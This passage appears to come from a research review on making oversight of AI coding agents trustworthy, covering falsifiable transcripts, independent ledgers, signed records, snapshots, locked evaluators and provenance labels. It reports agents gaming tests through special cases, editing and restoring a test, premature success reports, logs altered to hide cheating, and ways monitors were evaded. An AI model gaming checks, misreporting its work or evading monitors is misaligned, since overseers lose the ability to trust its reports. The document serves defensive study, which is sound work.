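Sonnet 5 had the best balance between catching alterations and avoiding false flags, but it would still be hard to use. If one record in a hundred were altered, Sonnet would correctly flag about 49 of every 10,000 records and wrongly flag about 495, so roughly one flag in eleven would be right. Gemini caught more alterations mainly because it flagged records more readily, whether or not they had been altered.

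The researchers kept fixing the program that made these alterations until Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, couldn't pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. Clumsier alterations would be easier to catch, but a model with time to plan might make less detectable ones than this program, which changed only one entry at a time.

In a separate test, researchers gave Sonnet and DeepSeek aider's false records, along with honest ones, and asked directly whether each was faithful. Sonnet flagged all 14 records with the invented sentence and DeepSeek flagged 11, probably because the sentence mentioned a test run whose output appeared nowhere in the record. But neither model could tell when a reply was missing. Sonnet flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones, while DeepSeek flagged more of the honest records than of the incomplete ones. Sonnet's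 response also depended on the question. When asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

Transcripts are still useful. With them, the three models correctly named the software fault the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code. They were much worse at judging their own evidence. When asked which of their quotations rested on something other than the agent's words, each model overestimated the share by between 18 and 55 percentage points. A reviewer that gives a confident and correct verdict may therefore be relying on the agent's account far more than it reports.

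### A second writer

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose a second record that the harness doesn't write, like the one made by the kernel probe that Pirch and colleagues used. A harness has to call the model and act on the computer, so Dai and colleagues recorded both activities. One program logged all traffic between harness and model, and another logged every process that started and every file that changed. In the first runs, a harness could in principle have added entries to this second record, though none did. Dai and colleagues made this impossible before the runs with GPT-5.5.

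Two automatic checks compare the ledger with the harness's record. The first looks for omissions, which are messages in the ledger that are missing from the record. The second looks for inventions or alterations, which are entries in the record with no counterpart in the ledger. Harnesses legitimately add some text, so the second check needs a short list of exemptions.

| Test | False or altered records reported | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
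|---|---|---|
| aider's false records | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| New records from five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses, rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The third row is the strongest evidence because the researchers committed to every rule before the records existed. For the second row, they added some exemptions after seeing the records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the check would have flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. The last row includes five omissions that the planned scoring script missed because it misread one harness's database format.

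The checks raised no false alarms in 84 records, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%. They found gaps in 15 of those records, but these were real omissions by SWE-agent. To make sure the rules weren't too lenient, the researchers also compared unaltered records with the ledger of a different task, and the checks flagged every one.

They then gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules and the ledger and asked it to add 100 false entries that would escape notice. The check caught all 65 entries with new text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine message, because it tested only whether the message had occurred at some point. A revised rule, which allows each genuine message to account for only one entry, caught all 50 attempts in the second round. It also produced a few more false alarms on one harness.

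A harness could also give the model the same false results that it writes in the record. In 14 runs, the researchers made a harness replace any failing test results with passing ones before either the model or the record received them. Eleven of those runs had a failing result to replace. A second writer that watched only the model's messages would have missed all 11 replacements, because the log of model traffic contained the false results too. The process log still had the exit code, a number that shows whether the test program succeeded or failed. It exposed the replacement in all 11 runs and raised no alarm in 14 ordinary runs.

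For the last tool call of a run, the ledger has the exit code but not the output text, because the harness never sends that output back to the model. The checks also ignore the prompts that the harness writes. The system's operator owns the ledger and could rewrite it. For the three harnesses in the third row, the model provider's own stored copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly. For the two later harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls.

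The second writer adds fairly little overhead. It added about a millisecond to each model call, and its log took up 2.8 times as much storage as the records, although the necessary content would fit in about 1.1 times as much. The log can also replace much of the harness's record. When Sonnet 5 was given the failing test, the final changes and only what the sandbox had captured from outside, it identified the fault in 86% of runs, compared with 91% when it had the harness's record instead of the sandbox's.

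In the main runs, giving the three models the ledger as well as the record didn't improve their answers about the fault. All three named it slightly less often, by about two percentage points at most, and in the GPT-5.5 runs Sonnet's rate fell by six points. The researchers didn't ask the models to look for alterations when they had the ledger, so it isn't clear whether a model could compare the ledger and the record itself, though a short program already does this well.

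### Judging an agent from a record it can't edit

A trustworthy record still has to reveal misbehaviour to its readers. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested this with programming tasks whose visible tests contradict their instructions, so an agent can pass them only by cheating. A program outside the agent's sandbox signed a record of every tool call. The kernel counted network packets, and hidden tests ran on a copy of the files after the sandbox stopped.

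Three of Anthropic's models cheated 55 times in the main comparison, always by writing code that treated the impossible test as a special case. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caught all 55 when given the full record. Fixed rules, which looked for signs such as changed test files or test values copied into the solution, caught 27. The judge and the rules each flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, though these runs contained odd behaviour, such as forbidden attempts to use the network.

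The judge's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Ghosh had asked the agent for a final report and the agent admitted the special case every time. The judge also caught all 55 from that report alone. When nobody asked for a report, Sonnet and Opus mentioned the special case in none of their 52 cheats. The judge also caught all 140 scripted cheats from the full record, though many were disguised.

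The signed record was most useful for events that left no trace in the finished work. In three runs, Sonnet changed the impossible test so that it would pass, ran the tests, and restored the original in its next call. A grader that compared the test file before and after the run would have found no difference. Ghosh had earlier reported that none of the cheats edited a test, but that was true only of the final files.

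### When the agent can edit its transcript

In those tests the judge read a transcript that the agent couldn't access. Ghosh also built a demonstration in which the agent could edit one copy of the transcript. The agents were scripts that didn't use a model, and simple keyword searches took the place of the judges.

| What the scripted agent did | Search of report, logs and final changes | Search of the transcript the agent can edit | Search of the harness's copy | Rules applied to the signed record |
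|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed success after a failing test | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Wrote a passing test log without running the tests | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Sent out a planted fake password | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Sent out the password, then rewrote its transcript | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |

The harness's unsigned copy was as good as the signed record for catching all of this because the agent couldn't reach it. The signatures protect against later changes to the record. When Ghosh removed the hidden calls from the signed record, verification failed.

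Because the judges were keyword searches, the demonstration shows that an agent can hide something from a reader of its transcript, but not how often a model judge would be fooled. A model might notice a gap or an inconsistency that a keyword search can't, although the readers in *Hearsay* were poor at noticing missing replies.

Ghosh then gave Sonnet 5.5 the same opportunity in 40 runs, and it never touched its transcript. With so few runs, the true rate could be as high as 8.8%. Ghosh told the agent about the transcript and where it was in only 20 of the runs, and for those alone the upper limit is about 17%. Even in those 20, none of its commands named the transcript's folder, so tampering seems never to have come up. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a model would do if it had a reason to hide something and had the transcript's location. During the July incident, OpenAI's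 models did sometimes try to alter their outputs or message logs to conceal cheating.

The judge and the fixed rules again caught different things. Sonnet cheated once, and the judge flagged it but the rules didn't. In another run, a command tried to contact the network, probably to check for software updates, and only the kernel's packet counter revealed it. In five runs, before running the tests, Sonnet wrote a report that they had passed, then corrected it after they failed. The judge flagged none of these reports. The rules flagged one at first, and all five after Ghosh fixed two scoring errors. Ghosh concludes that a judge should read the signed record and that fixed rules shouldn't replace the judge. This seems right, but the rules are easy enough to run as well, and here they flagged premature reports that the judge missed.

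An agent may also behave differently when it knows it is being recorded. On the same 60 impossible tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times with the standard prompt and 6 times when the prompt also said that the session was recorded. But a plain instruction not to special-case tests reduced the count to one, so the agent may have taken the notice mainly as a reminder to behave. In a later experiment, Ghosh offered Sonnet a second command line and falsely described it as unrecorded. Sonnet didn't use it for any of its four cheats.

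The agents and the judge in the main *Truthgate* tests were all Anthropic models. A judge from the same family might find the agents' cheats unusually easy to recognise, or might share their blind spots, and these tests can't distinguish the two. Each task involved a single function, and almost all the cheats were of the same kind. Outsiders also can't verify Ghosh's claim that the signing keys stayed out of the agent's reach. *Hearsay* used models from several companies, but its runs lasted at most seven minutes, and the researchers operated every system themselves. Neither study tested whether a capable agent with a reason to hide something would falsify its own record over a long job. Researchers could fairly easily extend Ghosh's pilot in that direction by using agents from several companies and tasks that draw attention to the transcript.

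## Snapshots: judging a fixed copy of the agent's work

A reviewer can learn from a good record how the agent fixed the date function, but the company ships the files, which can change after the grader has tested them. A snapshot prevents this time-of-check to time-of-use failure. The grader judges a copy that no one can change, and the company releases either that copy or nothing.

### The procedure

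When the agent reports that it has finished, the harness stops it and every process it started. A program outside the agent's sandbox then copies the project and computes the copy's digest, A. The grader tests the copy and records the verdict "A passed". The release program computes the digest of whatever it is about to publish and proceeds only if that digest is A.

Suppose a colleague saves a change to the date function during the tests. The project folder now has a different digest, B. The verdict on A is still correct, but nobody has judged B, so the release program rejects it. The company can publish the saved copy or have the new version graded. Nobody has to work out who made the change or whether it was harmless.

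The steps have to happen in this order, and each of them matters.

| Mistake | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The harness copies the files while the agent's processes are still running | The copy mixes old and new files |
| The agent makes the copy | The agent chooses what the grader judges |
| The grader tests the project before the harness copies it | The project changes between the test and the copy |
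| The harness computes the digest after the tests have run | The tests change some files, and the digest covers the changed ones |
| The verdict doesn't name a digest | The release program has no way to match the verdict to a version |
| The release program checks the digest, then reads the project folder again | The folder changes after the check |

The first mistake is easy to make, because a background process can keep running after the agent's last message. For example, a process might be renaming a function, first in the file that defines it and then in the file that calls it. If the harness copies the first file before the renaming and the second after it, the copy defines the function under its old name and calls it by its new one. The grader then judges a combination of files that never existed in the agent's workspace.

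*Defining Atomicity (and Integrity) for Snapshots of Storage in Forensic Computing* (2025), which is about copying storage for use as evidence, gives two standards for avoiding this. Let τ be the moment the snapshot is supposed to represent. Under the restrictive standard, no part of the storage may change between τ and the time the copying program reads that part. The permissive standard allows changes, as long as the snapshot contains the value each part had at τ. Stopping all the agent's processes meets the restrictive standard if nobody else can write to the files. The harness can't stop colleagues from working on a shared project, so there it has to aim for the permissive standard.

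Like the values in a hash chain, the digest needs protection. Before anyone relies on A, the harness should store it somewhere the agent can't write. *A distributed Integrity Catalog for digital repositories* (2014) reports a similar gap in its own system for archives. The gap lasts until an archive publishes its latest digests to other machines.

Someone can also pass off an old snapshot as the current one. *Practical Cryptographic Data Integrity Protection with Full Disk Encryption Extended Version* (2018) points out that if someone replaces the entire contents of a disk with an earlier snapshot, the user can't detect it without trusted information from elsewhere. In the running example, last month's version of the project may have a genuine pass even though someone has since found a serious bug in it. The release program must therefore check that a verdict is still in force as well as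 genuine.

### Storage that keeps old versions

Copying a large project in full takes time and space. A copy-on-write file system avoids most of this because its snapshot only records which blocks of data the files occupy. If a program later changes a file, the file system writes the new data to a fresh block and leaves the old block for the snapshot. Taking the snapshot is therefore almost instant, and the extra storage grows only with later changes. This also meets the permissive standard, since work can continue while the snapshot keeps the old values.

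Saving files takes little time compared with saving the memory of running programs. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured two systems that save the full state of an agent's virtual machine. CubeSandbox took 839.8 milliseconds per checkpoint, 84% of it on memory, and E2B took 1,072 milliseconds. Work on the file system accounted for at most 11% of any operation in either system. A grader that judges finished work usually needs only the files, but restoring an agent halfway through a job also requires its memory. At E2B's speed, saving a checkpoint at each of 100 steps would add nearly two minutes to the run.

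A snapshot is no use if the agent can delete it, and an agent with administrator rights can usually delete snapshots on its own machine. Write-once storage prevents this, because nobody can overwrite what it holds. *Self-Securing Storage* (Strunk, Goodson and colleagues, 2000) considers such systems too slow for everyday use and proposes instead that the storage device itself keep the old versions.

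The design assumes that an intruder may already control the computer that uses the device. The device saves a new version at every write and keeps the old one for a guaranteed period, whatever commands the computer sends. It also logs every request. To destroy the history, an intruder has to break into the device itself, which is hard because it does only one job and accepts only a few simple commands. Many earlier systems saved a version only when a program closed a file, so the program could decide which versions survived.

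Strunk and colleagues built a prototype and found that the protection made it less than 13% slower than similar storage. The log accounted for 1% to 3%. Clearing out expired versions could halve the speed in the worst case, but similar storage without a history also has to clear out old data. In their worked example, keeping the history added only about ten percentage points to that slowdown.

The guaranteed period depends on how much the computer writes. Based on three studies from that time, 10 gigabytes would hold ten days of history for servers that wrote a gigabyte a day, and more than 90 days for a research group that wrote less. Disks are much bigger now, but an agent that repeatedly rebuilds a large project can write a gigabyte in minutes.

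An intruder could also fill the history on purpose. The device would then have to delete old versions early, stop saving new ones or refuse all further writes. The first two would help the intruder, and the third would stop everyone's work. Strunk and colleagues suggest slowing down whichever machine is writing too much, which gives an administrator time to step in, though they had not yet tested this. Slowing the machine would suit agents fairly well, since a slow build does less harm than a missing history.

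### Snapshots inside the kernel

The monitors that Watson defeated read a program's memory once, and the kernel then read it again after the program had changed it. *Midas* (Bhattacharyya, Tesic and Payer, 2022) fixed this in Linux with snapshots that last only as long as one system call, so the kernel gets the same value each time it reads the same piece of a program's memory during that call.

Bhattacharyya's thesis, *Secure Interface Design* (2024), explains the method. The first time the kernel reads a page (a fixed-size block of memory), Midas makes the page read-only without copying it. If another part of the program then tries to write to the page, the processor alerts Midas, which saves a copy of the old contents. The write then goes to the original page, while the system call keeps using the copy. Midas deletes the copy when the call ends.

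Making the writer wait until the call finished would be simpler, but the call might be waiting for something only the writer can do, and then both would be stuck. For a similar reason, Midas exempts a call that programs use to wait for a value in memory to change. It also exempts two other calls.

This could also let system call filters check file names, because the filter and the kernel would read the same name. But Midas protects only memory, so a name can still come to refer to a different file, as Watson warned.

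Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 3.4%, ranging from 0.2% to 14% for programs that make many system calls. In *SafeFetch*, Duta, Aloserij and Giuffrida (2024) later tested Midas against their own alternative, which saves only the bytes the kernel reads, as it reads them.

| Test | Slowdown with Midas | Slowdown with SafeFetch |
|---|---|---|
| Phoronix (ordinary applications) | 3.2% | 1.2% |
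| OSBench (basic tasks, such as starting a program) | 15.4% | 1.3% |
| LMBench (delays in single kernel operations) | 35.9% | 4.4% |
| Worst single delay in LMBench | 279% | 22% |

The two teams nearly agree about ordinary applications, which spend little of their time on the operations that Midas slows most. They disagree about some basic tasks, such as creating a thread, which took 88% longer with Midas in the new tests but only about 5% longer in the original ones. Duta and colleagues think Midas is unusually sensitive to its environment. They were promoting a rival system, but they explain its advantage convincingly. Of the 317 million system calls they sampled, 64% read nothing from the program's memory and another 29% read only one item, so saving what the kernel reads adds very little overhead.

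Similarly, a gate for an agent's commands reads only a command and perhaps a script. Saving just those would take much less work than freezing the whole project for every command.

### Locked evaluators and hidden test data

A fixed copy of the agent's work doesn't help much if the grader comes from the agent's own workspace. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) studied this in *RewardHackingAgents*, using agents that build machine-learning models. The agent edits the code in a workspace, a program trains a model with that code, and an evaluation script reports the model's score on test data. The three tasks were predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences.

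An agent can cheat at these tasks by changing the evaluation script to report a better score, or by letting the training program use the test data, including the answers. Atinafu and Cohen compared four "trust regimes", which block one of these methods, both or neither. They tried scripted attacks that used both methods, and then ran ordinary agents whose instructions asked for a better score and didn't mention cheating.

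| Regime | Scripted changes to the evaluator succeeded | Scripted use of test data succeeded | Ordinary runs with a compromised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers locked the evaluator by computing the score with a clean copy of the code from outside the workspace. The agent could still edit the script in its workspace, but its edits no longer affected the score.

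Neither protection can replace the other. If a model has trained on the test answers, an unmodified evaluator will correctly report a high score, but that score is little evidence of how the model would do on new data. If the agent can rewrite the evaluator, it can report any score without seeing the answers. A snapshot of the finished work helps against a rewritten evaluator, because the grader can run clean evaluation code on it. The snapshot doesn't protect the test data, because the training program could already have read it, so the harness has to block access before training starts.

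The 50% figure is weak evidence of how often agents cheat. It pools two kinds of agent and was 50% for both language models tested, as would happen if one kind always changed the evaluator and the other never did. Both models, TinyLlama and a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, are also old and small. The ordinary agents made no recorded attempt to use the test data, but the logging could miss files that a separate process opened. The scripted results are more useful because they show what each protection blocks, regardless of how an agent tends to behave.

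Both protections together added about 2% to the running time when the agent changed nothing. With ordinary agents, locking the evaluator added between 25% and 31%, partly because their runs involved more rounds of evaluation.

### Grading files that arrive late

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 300 tasks, many of which involve simulated services such as email and calendars. Each run starts in a new sandbox that contains only what the agent needs for the task. The harness adds the grading scripts and reference answers after the agent has stopped, so the agent can't read or edit them while it works.

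The grader then uses three sources of evidence. The harness keeps, outside the sandbox, a trace of the agent's tool calls and their results. Each simulated service logs the requests it receives. A snapshot records the files and other results that the agent left behind. If a task says to draft an email but not send it, the snapshot can show that the draft exists, and the email service's log can show whether the agent sent it.

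Ye and colleagues wrote 125 rules about forbidden actions, such as emailing someone the task didn't authorise. A program checks the tool calls and service logs against these rules, and any match sets the task's score to zero. For comparison, they gave a model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, the full transcript and the source code of the benchmark's grader. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the grader had found. When they added the service logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms.

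The model therefore had the evidence but didn't apply the rules reliably, which is a good reason to check simple rules with an ordinary program. The comparison doesn't show how much the service logs add, because the tool calls in the transcript were already enough to reveal the violations. The logs would matter more with a harness like SWE-agent, whose records left out some of the model's tool calls.

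Claw-Eval also runs its checks inside the sandbox where the agent worked. If the agent has replaced a program that the checks rely on, the result could be wrong even though the grading scripts were added after the agent finished and are unaltered. Copying the agent's files into a new sandbox before grading would prevent this.

### Changes between snapshots

A snapshot at the end of a run can't show a change that the agent made and then undid, such as the test that Sonnet altered and later restored in Ghosh's experiments. *Co-processor-based Behavior Monitoring* (2018) describes the same weakness in security monitors that copy a computer's memory at intervals, because an intruder can remove its traces before each copy.

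Taking snapshots more often helps, but the processor time required rises quickly. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) considers small devices that repeatedly measure their own software to detect tampering. In its simplified example, a device would have to spend almost 80% of its processor's time on measurements to be sure of catching even the briefest change.

A harness can improve on a fixed timetable by taking a snapshot each time the agent acts. Saving the test files after every tool call would have caught Sonnet's edit, because Sonnet restored the original in a separate call. But one shell command can change a file, run the tests and change the file back, and the snapshots before and after that command would be identical.

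Another option is to record that a change happened. *CASU* (2022) describes a small piece of hardware that stores the time of the last change to a device's program memory where no software can alter it. Anyone who checks the device can then tell whether its software has changed since the previous check. A similar record for test files, kept outside the agent's reach, would show whether a test had changed during the run, but not how. Ordinary file timestamps aren't enough, because a program with sufficient permissions can reset them.

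Storage that saves every write would also keep the altered test itself. It could still miss some files, because computers often hold new data in memory before sending it to storage. If a program creates a file and quickly deletes it, the file may never reach storage.

### What the copy leaves out

The digest covers only what the harness copied. Suppose the date function works correctly only when an environment variable sets the time zone to London. If the harness copies the project folder but not the variable, the tests may fail on the copy even though they passed for the agent. A worse problem is that the grader's machine may happen to use London time while the customers' machines don't, so the tests pass but the released function gives wrong dates.

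Downloaded packages cause a similar problem. If the grader and the release program each fetch the latest version of a date library, they may get different versions, even though both started from files with digest A. The copy should include the packages, or at least a digest for each one. If the release program compiles the code, the harness should have it compile before grading, so that the grader tests the same build customers will receive.

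A snapshot of the project won't capture the agent's effects outside its machine, such as an email it sent or a record it changed in a remote database, and restoring the snapshot won't undo either action. The service that handled the request has to provide evidence of these actions, as the simulated services in Claw-Eval do.

A snapshot also preserves any false statements in the agent's work. If the agent typed a test log by hand, the log will have a valid digest and still describe a test that never ran. The grader should therefore ignore the agent's logs and run the tests itself. Running them executes code that the agent wrote, which gives the agent a new chance to influence the result. That code could, for example, alter the snapshot or its stored digest, so the grader should run the tests on a disposable duplicate isolated from both.

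## Provenance tracking: recording where each input came from

A digest identifies the files that a grader judged, but it doesn't record their provenance, which is who wrote them and what they were based on. A system can track provenance by attaching a label to each piece of data and computing a new label for anything a program derives from that data. A monitor could then distinguish a test log that the test program wrote from one that the agent typed.

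### Biba's rule

Under the classic rule for such labels, every program and file has an integrity level, and less trusted data must not determine more trusted results. The rule comes from Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. Military computers already had rules to stop secrets from reaching people without clearance, and Biba reversed them to protect data from corruption.

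In the best-known version, strict integrity, a program may read only files at its own level or higher, and may write only to files at its own level or lower. Biba proved that under these rules information can never move to a higher level. If data can get from file a to file b through any chain of programs, then level(b) ≤ level(a).

Strict integrity would make oversight impossible, because a highly trusted grader couldn't read the agent's code. Biba also described looser versions. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its level falls to match the least trusted thing it has read. The grader could read the code but couldn't write to a trusted score file afterwards. Biba disliked this policy because a program can lock itself out of files it needs and has to restart to recover. Under the ring policy, levels stay fixed and a program may read anything, but it has to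 check for itself whether what it reads is sound. Most monitors of AI agents probably work this way, whether or not their designers considered integrity levels.

The audit version of Biba's integrity model records, for each file, the least trusted data that could have affected it, without blocking any access. This suits a monitor's verdict, because whoever relies on the verdict can see the least trusted data that could have influenced it. The recorded trust level shows only who could have influenced the data, not whether the data is correct, so an agent's report can be more accurate than an operator's setting.

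### The label of one verdict

Suppose there are three levels of trust, from highest to lowest: the operator (the company that runs the harness), the user (the developer) and the agent. A reviewer with six inputs has to decide whether the new date function is fit for release.

| Input | Who could have influenced it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Grading instructions | The operator | Operator |
| Request to fix the function | The developer | User |
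| Tests, from a copy made before the run | The developer and colleagues | User |
| Changed date function | The agent | Agent |
| Test result | The agent, because the tests execute its code | Agent |
| Final report | The agent | Agent |

The verdict gets the lowest label among its inputs:

label(verdict) = min(operator, user, user, agent, agent, agent) = agent

Ignoring the final report doesn't raise the label, because the reviewer still depends on the code and the test result. The same is true of almost any useful verdict, since it has to depend on the agent's work.

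In endorsement, a trusted step examines a less trusted input and gives the result a higher label. For example, the harness could run the saved tests on an isolated machine and pass on only "passed" or "failed". If the operator endorses that result at the user's level, and the reviewer relies on nothing else from the agent, the verdict also gets the user's label. The verdict is then narrower, because it shows only that the function passed the developer's tests, not that it is correct.

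The release program could then require a verdict at the user's level. If a reviewer based its verdict on the agent's report, the verdict would carry the agent's label, and the release program would reject it. But the endorsed label is justified only if the agent's code couldn't tamper with the test result.

### What capabilities miss

Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy was to give the compiler a separate capability for each file. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved that this doesn't prevent every such attack.

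One definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks uses a small programming language in which code runs with the authority of different owners. A program meets the definition if the attacker gains nothing from the deputy. This means that, for every location the attacker wants to change, the attacker either can't affect what ends up there or could have written the same value there directly.

Capabilities prevent the Tymshare attack, in which the customer tells the deputy which file to write. They don't help when the deputy already has the right capability and the attacker influences what it writes. The deputy might copy a value from the attacker into a protected location, or use a setting the attacker controls to choose between two values of its own. Capabilities prevent all attacks only if trusted code never holds a reference to anything the attacker wants to change, and Rajani and colleagues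 admit that this restriction makes the language nearly useless.

Rajani and colleagues describe two schemes for tracking provenance. In the simpler one, every value carries a label for the least trusted source it came from, and the system refuses to write a value with a low label to a protected location. This catches untrusted values copied to that location, but misses cases where untrusted data determines which trusted value the program writes there. The full scheme also lowers the label of everything a program does inside a branch whose condition depended on untrusted data. Rajani and colleagues proved that the full scheme prevents all confused deputy attacks in their language, apart from steps that someone has explicitly endorsed. However, it also blocks some harmless programs and takes more computation to run.

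They also proved that information-flow integrity, the requirement that untrusted data never affect trusted data, is strictly stronger than freedom from confused deputies. Any program that satisfies it has no confused deputies, but a program that copies untrusted data into a trusted file violates it even if no attacker's code ever runs.

The exemption for endorsed steps is unavoidable, because a customer's program legitimately affects the bill for compiling it. Similarly, an agent's work has to affect its score, although capabilities can stop the agent from choosing where the grader writes that score. The full scheme would therefore prevent any score from being recorded until someone endorsed the step that computes it, and the proof doesn't cover that step.

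### Tracking in the operating system

An operating system's kernel can track provenance for a whole machine, because programs need it to open files, start other programs and use the network. *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel* (Bates et al., 2015) describes a system that records such events inside the kernel and protects the record from ordinary programs. CamFlow, a later system, also captures provenance inside the Linux kernel.

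For the date function, such a record could show whether any process the agent started wrote to the test files, and whether a test log came from the test program or a text editor. It would cover scripts and background processes that the harness does not track.

The kernel tracks only whole processes and files, though. If one process reads the developer's request and a downloaded web page and then writes a file, the kernel's records don't show which of the two the file's contents came from. The language model usually runs on another company's servers, so the kernel can record only the encrypted messages sent to and from it.

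### Tracking in the agent runtime

To protect agents from prompt injection, Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, both from 2025, track provenance inside the program that runs the agent.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. One model receives the user's request but no outside text, and it writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the plan. When the plan needs something from an untrusted document, the interpreter calls a second model, which has no tools, to extract it. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it applies a rule for that tool, for example that a new password must come from the user.

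Suppose the user asks the agent to message Bob, and the second model finds Bob's address in a chat channel. A planted message could make the model return someone else's address, but that address would still be labeled untrusted. A rule that recipients must come from a trusted source would then block the agent's message, but it would also do so if the address were correct.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system in which the planning model can change its plan as it goes. Each tool labels its results as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read them. If a result is less trusted than what the planner has seen so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. If the planner opens the variable, FIDES treats everything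 it does from then on as untrusted and blocks consequential actions such as payments.

A middle option is for the planner to query a separate model about the hidden text and restrict the form of the answer. A policy may allow the planner to act on a yes-or-no answer, because one bit of information leaves little room for a planted instruction.

### Security gained and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the set of 97 tasks from which Lilienthal and Hong built their benchmark. Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks turned off, and never with the checks on. These counts exclude some cases that AgentDojo scores as successes, including ones in which planted text changed what the agent wrote but not which actions it took. Excluding them is reasonable for an agent that sends messages, but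 it would be a serious omission for a monitor, whose main output is what it writes.

The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. The table shows completion rates without attacks, and its last row is an average weighted by the number of tasks in each group.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
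| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| All | 82% | 41% | 52% |

Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered only part of the loss. The policy makes some failures unavoidable, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Other failures occurred because the model used variables poorly, and a stronger model, o1, raised the completion rate for travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

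CaMeL's results are similar. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 97 tasks, without attacks, and it completed 49. They didn't run the model without CaMeL, so it isn't clear how much the protection reduced task completion. At least 22 of the failures came from bad plans that the rules had allowed.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that these comparisons are unfair, because a real agent without label checks would have to ask a person before every consequential action. They built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies and can plan around them. With the model o3-mini, these were the shares of AgentDojo tasks that each agent finished without asking anyone:

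| Agent | Tasks finished without human help |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent that asks only when a label check fails | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

On this measure, labels save human reviewers work. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 compared with 36.8 over the tasks each completed), although it completed slightly fewer tasks overall. But a label check can't replace a person looking for ordinary mistakes, and Kolluri and colleagues limit their claim to attacks.

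### When the agent is the untrusted source

All these systems trust the model that makes the plan. If the planner has read only the developer's request and decides on its own to loosen a test, FIDES labels the decision as trusted, because everything the planner read was trusted.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* counts the agent itself as one of the sources of its input. Extending this by giving everything the model writes the agent's label would not help distinguish one tool call from another, because the agent proposes all of them. With that label on every call, a rule that consequential calls must be trusted would block them all.

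Labels are more useful on the monitor's side. A harness could refuse to load any grading rule, permission or setting that derives from the agent's output, as ScopeGate requires for its policies. It could also show the monitor which parts of a proposed action the agent copied from the user and which it found or made up, a distinction that Anthropic's classifier can't make.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) tests ProvenanceGuard, a gate that runs three checks before each tool call. It checks whether the tool suits the request, whether each value in the call comes from something in the agent's context, and whether the request has only one reasonable interpretation. If a user says to "handle" an overdue bill and the agent proposes to pay it, the request should fail the last check.

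On average over eleven models, ProvenanceGuard misjudged 2.1% of the misaligned runs in one benchmark, compared with 44.3% for a model that simply judged each action. In a second benchmark, its error rate was 18.7%, compared with 32.4%, and it interrupted 13.0% of the successful runs, compared with 31.2%.

These results are encouraging for the oversight of overeager and mistaken agents, but She and colleagues exclude malicious ones. ProvenanceGuard also uses a language model to infer where a value came from, whereas FIDES computes the label. If the agent writes a value to a file and later reads it back, the value may look like outside evidence, so the label has to stay with the file.

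CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, relies less on the planner. It checks the whole plan, including the order of the steps, before any of it runs. For example, one rule lets an agent disconnect a computer from the network only after requesting approval. CaMeLoT was tested on four requests designed to produce bad plans, including one that told the agent to skip the approval. It rejected all four plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL flagged none of them. Checking the whole plan first works only if the agent can write it in advance. A coding agent usually can't, because it has to see why a test failed before it can decide what to change.

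### Labels that spread

If every output takes the least trusted label among its inputs, almost everything eventually becomes untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this a label explosion. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), which uses the older term "label creep", warns that it can make agents unusable without safe rules for relaxing labels.

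Part of the problem is imprecision. A runtime can't track what happens inside a language model, so it treats every input as having affected the output. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 12% to 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output in calls to language models from 2,103 groups of related open-source projects.

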